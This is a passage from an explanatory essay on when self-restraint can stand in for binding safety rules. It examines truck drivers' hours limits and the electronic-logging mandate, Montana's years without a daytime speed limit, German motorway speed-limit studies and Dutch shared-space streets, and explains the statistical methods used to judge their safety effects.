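# When self-restraint can replace binding safety rules

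## What it means to replace a rule with self-restraint, and how the effect is measured

Safety regulation works mostly through limits that people cannot set aside at will, such as a guard on a metal press, a speed limit enforced by fines, or an inspection that a car must pass before it returns to the road. Sometimes a legislature, regulator or company withdraws such a limit and leaves the decision to the people who take the risk. This has happened with speed limits, motorcycle helmets, factory rules and, more recently, AI companies' safety commitments. Accidents rose in some of these cases but not in others.

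American trucking is a current example. In 2020, a driver could work up to 14 hours a day, driving for up to 11 of them, and then had to take at least 10 hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which enforces these limits, has pre-tested a looser version and plans to open it to more drivers in 2027. Drivers in the trial must still take 10 hours off but may split them into two periods however they like, provided that one period includes at least five consecutive hours in the bunk of the cab (FMCSA, 2026). A parallel trial lets drivers pause the 14-hour clock for between 30 minutes and three hours. The trials are meant to study whether more control over their own schedules makes drivers safer and less tired, according to the U.S. Department of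 Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026).

### Barrier, rule, check and sanction

In everyday speech "the rule" covers four separate things, and an authority can withdraw any one of them alone.

- A physical or technical barrier makes the dangerous act impossible or difficult. A speed limiter in a truck's engine is one.
- A specific rule states what people must or must not do, such as the limit of 11 hours at the wheel.
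- An outside check brings breaches to light, as when an inspector at the roadside reads the driver's log.
- A sanction makes the breach costly: a fine, or an order to park the truck.

A hard constraint is a limit that an actor cannot ignore without consequence. A barrier is a hard constraint by itself, but a rule is one only if compliance is checked and violations are penalised. Self-restraint means that an actor limits its risky conduct by its own judgement, without a specific rule forcing it to.

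A binding rule has wording, a check on compliance and a sanction, and any of these can be weakened or removed separately. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) describes how easily and how often truckers misreported their hours when they kept them on paper, before electronic logs. The rule and the fine were still in force, but the check had failed. An authority can also give up the check on purpose and let people declare their own compliance or fitness, which is called self-certification. Or it can repeal the detailed rules and keep the sanction, under a general duty to keep people safe so far as is practicable. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no outside body can enforce, so it keeps little of a rule beyond the wording.

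### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, while Montana's requirement to drive at a "reasonable and prudent" speed was a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Kaplow (1992) argued that the two differ in when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, and a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody must determine the right number in advance. A standard is easier to write but takes more work to use, because every driver must judge the right speed on every bend, and a judge must do so again after a crash. People are also more likely to comply when they can easily find out what the law requires. Rules therefore work best where many people do the same thing often, and standards where situations are rare or vary a great deal.

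A rule's detail is separate from its timing, as Kaplow (2012) repeated in *General Characteristics of Rules*. A crude rule might set one speed limit for all roads, while a detailed rule might distinguish fifty kinds of road. Crude rules forbid some safe conduct and permit some dangerous conduct, which is the usual complaint against them.

*Safety regulation*, by the safety scientists Hale, Borys and Adams, draws a finer distinction between goals ("drive safely"), process rules ("conduct a risk assessment before any new task") and action rules ("wear an approved hard hat on the site"). An inspector can check on the spot whether an action rule is being followed, without waiting for an accident. But action rules multiply, and the more specific they become, the more exceptions they have, including cases where following the rule is dangerous. The paper also notes that somebody always has to decide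 on the specific action. If the regulator doesn't, the firm or the worker must do so each time, which takes time, motivation, competence and authority. Repealing a rule therefore passes the rule-making down to people who may or may not have these.

### Why self-restraint might hold, and why it might fail

The most obvious reason for restraint is fear of injury, since a driver who falls asleep at the wheel may die. Local knowledge also helps, because firms tend to know their own technology better than the regulator does. Hale and colleagues report that outside rules can weaken this knowledge, as small companies that face detailed rules tend to wait for the inspector, ask what to do, and do exactly that. Liability encourages restraint through the threat of a lawsuit after the harm, and social norms do so through colleagues and the wish to do a good job.

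Reputation can also restrain firms. Unsafe-driving violations lower a trucking firm's safety score, which costs it business from careful shippers and raises its insurance premiums, as the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* explains. Many of the largest carriers installed electronic logs years before the law required them. Before the law changed, their drivers had hours violations in only 1 to 2 percent of inspections, according to the National Academies. Large carriers differ from small ones in many other ways, so reputation may not be the whole explanation, but some firms did keep to the hours limit without the device mandate.

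External harm, by contrast, falls on people other than the one who takes the risk. Between 2016 and 2021, crashes of combination trucks (a tractor pulling a trailer) killed roughly 500 truck drivers and 2,800 people in other vehicles each year. Truckers are not to blame for all of these deaths. In an older federal study of crashes between trucks and passenger vehicles, investigators attributed the principal failure to the other driver in 56 percent of cases. But a trucker who considers only the danger to himself still leaves out most of the people killed in these crashes.

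People also misjudge risk, and accidents are too rare to do much to correct them. A driver who has arrived safely after fifty tired trips wrongly learns that driving tired is safe. Competition further discourages restraint. Most long-distance drivers earn by the mile or by the load, and the National Academies cite estimates that 33 to 43 percent of truckers hauling produce or refrigerated goods out of Florida would have had to speed to meet their schedules within the legal hours. If these drivers obey both rules, they lose the job, or at least the next load.

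Finally, a limit may matter only for a reckless minority. The National Academies tracked 1,365 carriers with 100 or more trucks over 14 years and found that their rankings on crashes and unsafe driving changed little from year to year. If the same carriers remain the most dangerous, repealing a limit can raise the number of deaths even when the typical carrier's conduct doesn't change.

### Risk compensation

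People who favour removing a constraint often count on risk compensation, a change in behaviour that offsets part of the effect of adding or removing a safety measure. Drivers may follow more closely when they have better brakes, for example, and slow down when they meet an unmarked junction. The idea is sound, but the effect on safety depends on the size of the offset. Suppose that removing a rule would raise accidents by 20 percent if nobody changed their behaviour. If extra caution cancels half of that increase, accidents still rise by 10 percent. Safety stays the same if the offset is 100 percent and improves only if it is larger.

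People offset a change in danger only if they notice it, can respond to it, and gain more from responding than they give up. They have little reason to compensate for danger to strangers. So the argument is strongest where the hazard is visible and the person who misjudges it gets hurt.

### The reverse case: electronic logs in trucks

The best evidence from trucking concerns a constraint that the government tightened. On 18 December 2017, it began to require electronic logging devices, which record driving time and are hard to falsify, in nearly all heavy trucks. The devices made the existing limits on hours easier to check without changing them. Strict enforcement, with higher penalties for driving without a device, began on 1 April 2018. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

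Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, tested this with a difference-in-differences design. They measured the change among small carriers, which the mandate affected most, and subtracted the change over the same months among eight large carriers that already used the devices. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

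Compliance with the hours rule improved a great deal. In *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an account of their earlier analysis for MH&L News, the three researchers report that inspectors found intentional hours violations in 10.6 percent of inspections of independent owner-operators before the mandate, 8.0 percent under light enforcement and 6.0 percent under strict enforcement. The second drop suggests that the sanction improved compliance beyond what the check achieved alone.

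Owner-operators' unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose 43.4 percent, from 248 a week to 356, compared with a 6.5 percent rise for large carriers. The published estimate for single-truck carriers is lower, at 26 percent. Weekly crashes rose 11.6 percent among owner-operators. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reports a 9 percent rise among carriers with two to 20 trucks. Scott and colleagues conclude only that small firms' crashes did not fall relative to those of large firms and may have risen.

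They attribute this to pay. A driver who earns by the load and can no longer work past the hours limit can only make up the income by driving faster. They call this offense displacement, meaning that people cut back on a monitored violation and commit more of another. It resembles risk compensation, but the motive is lost income rather than a feeling of safety. The exchange was probably bad for safety, since the National Academies found that crashes are more closely associated with driving violations than with hours violations.

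The crash result is weaker than the compliance result. The researchers adjusted for freight volume and the number of registered carriers, but their design assumes that crashes at small and large firms would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Owner-operators respond more strongly to high freight prices than large fleets do, so a change in the market could explain part of the gap. The speeding result has also been disputed within the industry. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* presented the view that speeding violations had fallen, because carriers often buy speed-tracking systems along with the logs. The data end only five months into strict enforcement.

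A driver who regains flexibility may slow down, but he may also drive just as fast and for longer, so the finding does not necessarily hold in reverse.

### How to tell whether safety held

The simplest design is the before-after comparison, which compares accidents at one place, or among one group, before and after a change. The sleeper-berth trial uses this design. FMCSA (2025) planned for about 256 drivers to spend one month under the existing rule and three months exempt from it. Comparing each driver with his own record removes differences between people. But weather, traffic and freight also change between the first month and the fourth, and drivers who volunteer for a trial may be more careful than others.

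A second weakness of before-after comparisons is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad or good year to be followed by a more ordinary one. Take 100 junctions that each average four accidents a year. By chance alone, about two of them will have nine or more in any given year. If the council rebuilds those two, accidents there will probably fall by more than half the next year, even if the rebuilding has no effect. The same error can make a repeal look harmful. If a legislature drops a rule after an exceptionally safe year, accidents will probably rise the next year even if the repeal has no effect.

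When one state or country changes its law and others do not, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted average of the unchanged places. They choose the weights so that this average closely follows the changed place for years before the reform. The gap between the two after the reform is the estimated effect. This method accounts for shocks that affect all the places alike, such as a recession. It cannot separate the effect of the reform from that of something else that happened in the same place at the same time, and the estimate is unreliable if the two matched poorly in the earlier years.

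A randomised trial gives the clearest evidence about cause, because chance decides who is released from the rule, so the two groups differ only by luck. Such trials are scarce in safety, and the National Academies know of none that compares ways of paying commercial truck drivers. A trial also releases only a few people while their competitors remain bound, so it cannot show what would happen if everyone were released and firms had to keep up with the least careful one.

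Accident investigators start from one disaster and reconstruct the chain of decisions that led to it. They can often show that a missing check let an error through, but because they cannot show how often the same gap did no harm, they cannot say how often such gaps lead to accidents. Inquiries also lean towards new rules as the remedy, and Hale and colleagues note that these tend to follow when investigators trace serious accidents to gaps in the rules, as they often do.

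### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Many defences of self-restraint rest on a clean record, and a clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose that every operation carries the same small probability p of an accident, independent of the others. The chance of n operations without any accident is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

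(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is therefore about 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, more than a third of 1,000-run series would still be clean. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes three million operations without an accident. The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same, so a thousand safe trips on dry roads are little evidence of safety on ice.

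A trial the size of the sleeper-berth trial cannot settle the question by counting deaths. Its 256 drivers, over three exempt months, make 64 driver-years. Even if none of them had a fatal crash, the upper bound would be 3/64 per driver-year, or about one fatal crash for every 21 years of driving. At that rate, 64,000 drivers would have about 3,000 fatal crashes a year, roughly the total for all US combination trucks.

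Researchers therefore count more frequent events instead, such as hard braking and near-crashes, which cameras and sensors in the cab record. A substitute measure is useful only if it rises and falls with accidents. Hours violations, another substitute, fell after the log mandate, but small carriers' crashes did not.

### Five questions for every case

The cases differ too much for a single measure of success, but the same five questions apply to each.

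1. What did the authority or company withdraw: a barrier, a rule, a check or a sanction? Two reforms that both go by the name of deregulation may have removed quite different things.
2. What stayed in place? Courts, insurers, a general duty or the shape of the road may go on restraining people after the rule has gone.
3. Who bears the harm? Fear of injury protects a motorcyclist from his own mistakes better than it protects the family in the next car from a trucker's.
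4. How fast do errors show? A driver who takes a corner too fast finds out at once, whereas a plant that neglects maintenance may run for years.
5. What does competition reward? Where customers and insurers can see safety and pay for it, restraint is good business. Where they pay for speed alone, the careful firm loses work to the careless one.

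## Driving without a speed limit in Montana and Germany

Montana, a thinly populated US state, had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars from 8 December 1995 to 28 May 1999. The law required only that drivers choose a reasonable speed. Large parts of Germany's motorway network, the Autobahn, have had no binding limit for almost all of the time since 1952. Montana's period without a limit was short, and the state has so few fatal accidents that the yearly figures vary a good deal by chance. The German evidence is better and comes from a large road experiment in the 1970s and a statistical study published in 2025.

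### The limit Montana gave up

In 1974 the federal government set a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. The limit on Montana's rural interstates, the motorways outside towns, rose to 65 mph in April 1987. When Congress repealed the national limit in December 1995, most western states set higher limits. Montana instead returned to its "basic rule", a 1955 law that required people to drive at a speed suited to the conditions.

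The speed limit that Montana repealed was barely a hard constraint, because the penalty was token and the limit had done little to hold drivers back. The state treated daytime speeding as a waste of fuel and fined drivers $5. By 1986 the average speed on rural interstates was about 60 mph, or 5 mph over the limit, according to the Montana Legislative Audit Division's *Montana Speed Limit Analysis* (1997). In the year to September 1995, the last before the repeal, the average was 64.5 mph when the limit was 65, so a large share of drivers must have exceeded it.

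Several other restraints remained. A speed limit still applied at night, and during the day on stretches with a posted speed. The highway patrol could ticket drivers for unreasonable speed, and reckless and careless driving were still offences.

### Why the Supreme Court rejected the standard

The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997) set a standard in Kaplow's sense. It required drivers to keep to a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", taking into account the traffic, their brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the slope, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead.

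On a Sunday morning in March 1996, patrolman Kenneth Breidenbach followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new sports car for eight miles at a steady 85 mph and then gave him a ticket. The road was dry and almost empty, but it was narrow and hilly, with no shoulders and an occasional frost heave, a bump that forms when the ground freezes. Two juries convicted Stanko. The Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction by four votes to three in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) and struck down the speed part of the basic rule as unconstitutionally vague.

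The majority held that people must be able to find out what a criminal law forbids before they act, and that police and juries must not make up the policy case by case. One judge asked the state's Attorney General how fast a driver could go and be sure of obeying the law in a new car, on a clear day, on a dry road and in light traffic. The Attorney General replied that it depended on the place and ultimately on the officer's discretion. The about 190 officers who patrolled the roads had no guidelines on what speed broke the rule. Breidenbach himself thought 85 mph was too fast but offered no opinion on what speed would have been right.

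The judges also doubted that drivers could work out a safe speed themselves. It depends on how far ahead the driver can see and how far the car needs to stop, and highway engineers normally calculate it and put up a sign. At Stanko's 85 mph, a car needs roughly 530 feet to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking on a dry road. Breidenbach, driving 249 to 374 feet behind, never lost sight of the car, so the view was clear for at least that distance, but not necessarily for 530 feet. Justice Regnier, dissenting, pointed to the patrolman's testimony that Stanko could not have stopped for an obstruction beyond the crest of a hill. Stanko testified that he felt safe, drove 50,000 miles a year and had never had an accident.

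Chief Justice Turnage, also dissenting, objected that drivers had apparently understood the rule for 43 years. For about half of that time, however, a national speed limit had also applied, so drivers and police had a number to go by.

The ruling came on 23 December 1998. For the next five months Montana could not punish anyone for daytime speed alone where no numerical limit applied, although it could still prosecute drivers who lost control or endangered others. CBS News' *Montana OKs A Speed Limit* reported that the legislature, which had rejected a speed limit in 1997, now passed one overwhelmingly. The new limits were 75 mph on interstates and, on most two-lane roads, 70 mph by day and 65 at night. A later version of the law, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions*, still requires drivers to keep to a reasonable and prudent speed even when they are under the numerical maximum.

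### Speeds and deaths after the repeal

The average speed on rural interstates rose from 64.5 mph in fiscal 1995 to 68.9 mph in fiscal 1998, according to the Montana Legislative Audit Division's *Speed Limit Analysis Update* (1999). Part of this rise may reflect an older trend, since the average also rose by about 3 mph between 1982 and 1986, when the limit didn't change. But the measurements cover whole days, including the hours when a limit applied, so the daytime rise may have been larger.

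An average speed of 69 mph on open interstates is evidence of some self-restraint. But the 85th-percentile speed, which 85 percent of drivers do not exceed, was rising faster than the average and had reached 79.4 mph by 1998.

The death rate first fell and then jumped. The auditors compared Montana with eleven other western and central states, all of which except Oregon had raised their limits to 70 or 75 mph by mid-1996. The table gives deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in Montana and the four states that border it.

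| State | New rural interstate limit | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | none by day | 2.28 | 2.12 | 2.82 |
| Idaho | 75 mph | 2.13 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Wyoming | 75 mph | 2.41 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| North Dakota | 70 mph | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.47 |
| South Dakota | 75 mph | 2.06 | 2.24 | 1.86 |

The result depends on the year. In 1996, the first year without a limit, Montana's rate fell by more than the simple average for its four neighbours. By 1997 that average had fallen from 1.93 to 1.79, while Montana's rate had risen by almost a quarter. For 1998 the auditors projected a rate of about 2.6, still above the 1995 level.

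The neighbours are also an imperfect comparison group. They had raised their limits too, so comparing Montana with them shows the difference between a high limit and none, but not what would have happened if Montana had kept 65 mph. Road deaths in small states also vary a lot from year to year. In South Dakota, deaths in the first eight months of the year rose from 104 in 1995 to 124 in 1996, then fell to 84 in 1997.

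Montana counted 186 fatal accidents in 1995, 177 in 1996, 223 in 1997 and 194 in 1998. Chance typically moves a yearly count of about 180 by some 13 accidents in either direction, and by more than 26 in about one year in twenty. If the repeal had raised fatal accidents by 10 percent, or 18 a year, the increase would have been too small to detect in a single year's count. The 1997 count is too high to attribute comfortably to chance, so the question is where the extra accidents happened.

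Counts of all accidents, including minor ones, would normally help because they are larger. They rose by about a fifth from 1995 to 1996. But the highway patrol introduced a new database and accident form in January 1996, so better recording may explain some of the increase.

### Most of the extra accidents happened at night

The auditors sorted the fatal accidents by light conditions and by whether a posted limit was in effect.

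| Fatal accidents in Montana | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 111 | 124 | 125 |
| By night | 66 | 99 | 69 |
| Posted limit in effect | 87 | 122 | 105 |
| No posted limit in effect | 90 | 101 | 89 |

Fatal accidents in Montana rose by 46 from 1996 to 1997, and 33 of that increase occurred at night, when a speed limit still applied. Fatal accidents rose by half at night and by 12 percent during the day. The lack of a daytime limit can't have directly caused the increase at night. It could have done so indirectly, if people who got used to driving fast by day kept doing so at night, but then fatal night accidents should have stayed high in 1998, when speeds were even higher. Instead, they fell almost to their 1996 level.

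Alcohol is more likely to be part of the explanation. Where a posted limit was in effect, fatal accidents involving both alcohol and speed rose from 24 to 40 and then dropped to 26. Seat belt use does not explain the jump, because about two thirds of the people killed were unbelted or improperly belted in all three years.

Some figures do count against the repeal. On roads with no posted limit in effect, speed-related fatal accidents rose from 31 in 1996 to 47 in 1997, and there were still 39 in 1998. Daytime fatal accidents did not fall back in 1998 either. But a rise from 111 to 125 could be due to chance, and the day and night counts start in 1996, after the repeal, so they cannot show the effect of removing the limit.

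Al Goke, head of the state's Traffic Safety Bureau, told CBS News that visitors came to Montana to see how fast their cars could go. A minority of drivers like these could add deaths without raising the average speed much, though the accident counts are too small to test this. On this evidence, the repeal probably made driving somewhat faster, and its effect on deaths could have ranged from none to a moderate increase.

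### The claim of a record low without limits

Some drivers' advocates draw a much stronger conclusion. *Montana* (2010), a blog repost of a text from a highway safety website, presents the state as a paradox, claiming that fatal accidents fell to a record low in the last five months without daytime limits, after the Stanko ruling, and began rising once the limits returned.

Even if the count is right, five months is a very short period. At Montana's usual rate, about 75 fatal accidents would occur in that time, and chance alone could raise or lower that number by more than a fifth. The five months also ran from late December to late May. In 1996 the state had about 14 fatal accidents a month through the end of July and 16 a month afterwards, so some increase after May is normal. Accidents were also already falling from their 1997 peak, as expected from regression to the mean.

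The claim also leaves out most of the nearly 42 months when Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars. That period included 1997, when 265 people died on the state's roads, the most since the early 1980s.

The advocates have some support from guidelines that the Federal Highway Administration issued in 1985, which state that drivers have the fewest accidents at around the 85th-percentile speed and that those who go much slower or faster than the traffic have more. If so, a limit well below what most people consider safe may do little good, but that is a reason to set a realistic limit rather than to have none. In Montana the gap between the average and the 85th-percentile speed widened after the repeal, which by the same reasoning should have made the roads more dangerous. The International Transport Forum's *Speed and Crash Risk* reviewed eleven cases from ten countries that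 had changed their limits or introduced large-scale automatic speed control, and found that higher speeds were associated with more crashes and more severe ones.

### Germany's experiment of the 1970s

Germany introduced a recommended motorway speed of 130 km/h (81 mph) on a trial basis in 1974 and made it permanent in 1978. Nobody can fine a driver just for exceeding the recommended speed. Local limits apply on some stretches, but about 70 percent of the network has no binding limit, and speeds of 150 km/h and more are not unusual there.

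The Federal Highway Research Institute, the government's road research body, tested the recommendation against a binding limit of 130 km/h from 1974 to 1976, and results followed in 1977. *The effect of speed limits on accident frequency on the German Autobahn* (Metz-Peeters, 2022) describes the experiment, which covered almost 3,000 km of motorway, counting each direction separately. Half of the roads had the binding limit in the first year and the other half in the second.

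The swap removes two problems that spoil the Montana figures. Suppose the two groups of roads have usual crash levels a and b, the two years add y₁ and y₂ (because of weather or fuel prices, say), and the limit adds L, which is negative if the limit saves lives.

- In the first year, group A has the limit and a crash level of a + y₁ + L. Group B has b + y₁.
- In the second year, group A has a + y₂. Group B now has the limit and a level of b + y₂ + L.

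Take the limited group minus the unlimited group in each year and add the two differences:

(a + y₁ + L − b − y₁) + (b + y₂ + L − a − y₂) = 2L

The differences between the roads and between the years cancel out, and half of the sum is the effect of the limit. The binding limit reduced crashes with injuries by about 10 percent and deaths and severe injuries by about 20 percent.

This is strong evidence about German motorways in the 1970s. Since then, cars have become safer but also faster, traffic has grown heavier and the roads have improved. Nobody knows whether these changes have made the effect larger or smaller. The experiment also cannot show whether the recommended speed itself did any good, because both groups of roads had at least a recommended speed.

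Later trials were smaller and mostly had similar results. After Brandenburg introduced a 130 km/h limit on 124 km of motorway, the cost of crashes there fell 26.5 percent relative to other roads. But authorities usually chose roads with bad accident records for these trials, so some improvement was likely even without a limit. A trial in Hesse in the 1980s found fewer crashes on motorways with a limit but higher crash rates on parallel roads, perhaps because some drivers moved there to avoid the limit. A new large experiment would be the best way to address these problems, but Metz-Peeters's 2022 presentation of the study describes it as politically not feasible.

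### How Metz-Peeters estimated the effect of a limit

Maike Metz-Peeters, an economist at Ruhr University Bochum, therefore based her study on existing roads. She presented an early version in 2022, and a journal published the final article in August 2025.

She divided the motorways of 12 of the 16 German states into 500-metre segments and counted the crashes with injuries or deaths on each from 2017 to 2019. She also included data on traffic, curves, slopes, ramps, road surface, weather and the region's population. After she dropped segments with missing data, the 2022 version had about 20,450 left, roughly half of the network.

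A direct comparison of segments with and without a speed limit is misleading. In the 2022 data, segments with a limit of 120 km/h (75 mph) had 18 percent more crashes with light injuries than unrestricted segments, 15 percent fewer with severe injuries and 12 percent fewer fatal crashes. The limited segments probably had more minor crashes because authorities put limits where the road is busy or dangerous, not because the limit causes them.

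To compare similar road segments, Metz-Peeters used a causal forest, a machine-learning method built from many decision trees. Each tree splits the segments by one characteristic at a time, such as traffic above or below some level, until the segments in each group are similar. The splits separate segments where the limit seems to have a large effect from those where the effect seems small. Each tree uses one part of its data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effect, so that chance patterns in the first part don't distort the estimate.

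Before it compares segments, the method makes two predictions for each of them from its characteristics: the crash rate, m̂, and the probability of having a limit, ê. It then looks only at what the predictions fail to explain. With Y for the actual crash rate and W equal to 1 on a segment with the limit and 0 on one without, the estimated effect for a segment with characteristics x is:

τ̂(x) = Σ α(x)(Y − m̂)(W − ê) / Σ α(x)(W − ê)²

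The sums run over all segments, and the weight α(x) is larger for segments that often end up in the same final group as x. Suppose a segment has a speed limit but had only a 20 percent chance of getting one, so W − ê is 0.8. If it has fewer crashes than predicted, it moves the estimate towards showing that the limit prevents crashes.

Speed limits often cover many kilometres in a row, so an algorithm can learn to recognise the region instead of the reasons for the limit. Metz-Peeters therefore tested the predictions on whole stretches of motorway left out of the training data. An ordinary model identified only 7 percent of the segments with a limit there, and her corrected model identified 49 percent. She concentrated on limits of 120 km/h because limits of 130 occur mainly in three regions, and limits of 100 tend to mark stretches with dangers that the data do not capture.

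Even the corrected model leaves out much of what leads an authority to set a limit. Metz-Peeters therefore assumes that segments with a limit are, on average, more dangerous than comparable segments without one, in ways the data do not show. If so, the comparison understates the benefit of a limit. For example, if a limit cuts fatal crashes by 35 percent but the limited segments start out 10 percent more dangerous, the measured reduction will be only 28.5 percent, since 0.65 × 1.10 = 0.715.

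The assumption is plausible because danger is a common reason for a limit. It could fail if limits were concentrated where people drive carefully anyway. Metz-Peeters looked for characteristics that might have this effect and left them out of the prediction where necessary, but nobody can check characteristics missing from the data.

### Results and their reach

According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Fewer Traffic Deaths with a Speed Limit of 75*, a local limit of 120 km/h reduces crashes with light injuries by 9 percent, crashes with severe injuries by 26 percent and fatal crashes by 35 percent. The larger reductions for more serious crashes make physical sense, since extra speed makes a crash more violent as well as more likely.

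The result for fatal crashes is the least certain because such crashes are rare. In the 2022 data, segments with a 120 km/h limit had only about 44 in three years. The 2022 version estimated a reduction of 24 percent in fatal crashes and 21 percent in severe ones, with no statistically clear effect on light ones. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its exact size.

Findings about where limits work best are even weaker. The 2022 version found clear effects only on busier roads, whereas Metz-Peeters's *The Effects of Mandatory Speed Limits on Crash Frequency* and the 2025 article found larger effects on less congested ones. The later result makes sense because heavy traffic slows everyone down anyway, while an emptier road allows large differences in speed. If it holds, it would also be a reason not to lift limits when traffic is light. But only some of the differences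 are statistically significant, and Metz-Peeters calls for further study.

Extending a 120 km/h limit to every unrestricted segment would prevent about 53 fatal crashes a year, in which 58 people die, and 649 severe crashes, in which about 904 people are seriously injured. It would save about 216 million euros a year in accident costs. Metz-Peeters warns that a general limit might not work like the local limits she studied. Drivers might get used to lower speeds everywhere, which would prevent more crashes. Or they might stop seeing the existing limits as a warning of danger, and crashes on those stretches could rise. Neither her data nor a local experiment can settle this, because both show only how limits work in a country where most motorways have none.

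### The case against a general limit

The VDA, the German carmakers' association, accepts limits on motorway sections with a high accident risk, heavy traffic or construction work, but rejects a general limit on unobstructed stretches. Volker Wissing, then the federal transport minister, called driving speed citizens' personal responsibility "as long as others are not endangered". Opponents also argue that a limit would make journeys longer, cost money, restrict people's freedom and do little for safety or the climate.

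Wissing's condition is hard to meet on a motorway. A driver who chooses to go 180 km/h may hit a slower car that pulls out in front of him, and the people in that car did not choose his speed.

The argument for targeted limits is stronger and fits some of the evidence. Metz-Peeters measured the effect of limits that authorities had placed at particular spots, so her results most directly support adding local limits. They also count against the belief that the remaining unrestricted stretches need no limit, although her total for those stretches assumes the effect carries over to roads that authorities have so far judged safe enough without one.

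A peer-reviewed study of a 130 km/h limit directly challenges the economic argument. It puts the net gain to society at 950 million euros a year or more, according to *A speed limit on German motorways could bring EUR 1 bn* (2023), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which favours a limit. Such totals depend on the values assigned to travel time, emissions and lives. People who value the freedom to choose their speed for its own sake may accept the crash estimates and still oppose a limit. As of September 2025, Germany still had only the recommended speed on its unrestricted motorways.

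### Why low death rates do not show that the missing limit is harmless

Defenders of the unrestricted Autobahn often point to its low death rate. Andreas Scheuer, a former transport minister, called German motorways the safest in the world, and the Montana advocates say they are safer than comparable American highways.

Motorways are safe mainly because of their design. A barrier separates the two directions, there are no junctions where traffic crosses, and pedestrians and cyclists stay off. These features keep deaths per kilometre low with or without a speed limit. Comparisons between countries also reflect differences in seat belt use, drink-driving, cars and emergency care.

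Scheuer's claim is also wrong on the figures. According to ETSC's *Autobahn speed limit “would save 140 lives”*, Germany ranked only tenth among the European countries that publish deaths per billion kilometres of motorway travel, and its risk of death was about twice that in Britain or Denmark. The German Road Safety Council found an average of 25 percent more deaths on sections without a limit. But the ranking does not prove the opposite case either, since the same differences between countries affect it.

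Comparisons within Germany can mislead in a different way, because authorities limit the dangerous stretches first. Suppose a limit cuts deaths by 35 percent, and an unrestricted stretch has 2.0 deaths per billion kilometres while a limited one has 2.2. The unrestricted stretch looks safer, but it would have only 1.3 with a limit, and the limited stretch would have about 3.4 without one.

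## Town streets with the signs and signals removed

German motorways are safe largely because they keep cars away from pedestrians, cyclists and crossing traffic. Shared space, an approach to designing town streets, mixes them. Engineers remove traffic lights, signs, road markings and often kerbs, and road users work out among themselves who goes first. Hans Monderman (1945–2008), a traffic engineer from the Dutch province of Friesland, began developing the approach in the early 1990s, and towns elsewhere in Europe, in New Zealand and in Australia have since tried it. Accidents fell at some of the redesigned sites and rose at others, but most of these sites have too few accidents to show whether the design caused the change.

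### Monderman's idea

Monderman thought that drivers take signs and signals as an assurance that someone else has dealt with the danger, so they stop paying attention. A driver who doesn't know who has priority must slow down to watch the other people on the street. *Space for People, Not for Cars*, a sympathetic article in the magazine Works That Work, reports that Monderman liked to test a busy crossing by walking across it backwards with his eyes closed.

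From 2004 to 2008 Monderman led the experts on Shared Space, a European project that built seven trial schemes. The project's *Final Evaluation and Results* (2008) puts the critical speed, below which people can communicate by gestures and eye contact, at around 30 km/h (19 mph). According to the evaluation, the look of a street influences speed more than a legal limit does, and some uncertainty makes people more careful.

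This is risk compensation used on purpose, and research on drivers partly supports the idea. Edquist and Corben (2012) write in *Potential application of Shared Space principles in urban road design* that drivers slow down on narrow roads and speed up where clear lines guide them. They also slow down where they can't see far ahead, but not enough to react in time if someone emerges from the hidden area. Drivers may also become less cautious as they get used to a street, just as people who know a railway crossing are less likely to look for trains. Monderman accepted that about 15 percent of drivers would behave badly under any rules.

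### What stayed in force

Monderman's best-known schemes are in Drachten, a town of about 45,000 people in Friesland. Drivers there still faced a sanction if their judgement failed, because general traffic law still applied, including the 50 km/h (31 mph) limit and the duty to give way to traffic from the right at junctions without signs. Dutch law also presumes that a driver who collides with a pedestrian or cyclist is at least partly liable.

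The layout of the streets also contributed to safety. At the Kaden junction in Drachten, bollards still keep cars out of the pedestrian areas. In the village of Opeinde, engineers removed kerbs and markings but also narrowed the road from nine metres to six and paved it with brick. Collisions there fell from 32 in five years, one of them fatal, to six in three years. The narrower road may explain much of the drop, since it limits speed whether or not drivers choose to be considerate.

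Another Drachten crossroads, between the Kaden and a street called Dwassva, had 20 accidents in the six years before its signals were removed and seven in 2001, after the removal. The authorities then tightened a rule there, cutting the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h. At the earlier rate, seven or more accidents would occur by chance in about one year in twenty, so the increase may have been real, but one year of data is too little to be sure.

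### Accidents at three Dutch sites

The most useful figures come from Gerlach, Boenke and colleagues (2008), in *Sinn und Unsinn von Shared Space* ("Sense and Nonsense of Shared Space"). Edquist and Corben reproduce their accident counts, which include accidents that only damaged vehicles. The table omits the years of building work.

| Site | Years compared | Accidents per year before | Accidents per year after | Injury accidents before and after |
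|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laweiplein, Drachten | 1997–2000 and 2002–06 | 10.3 | 3.4 | 8 and 2 |
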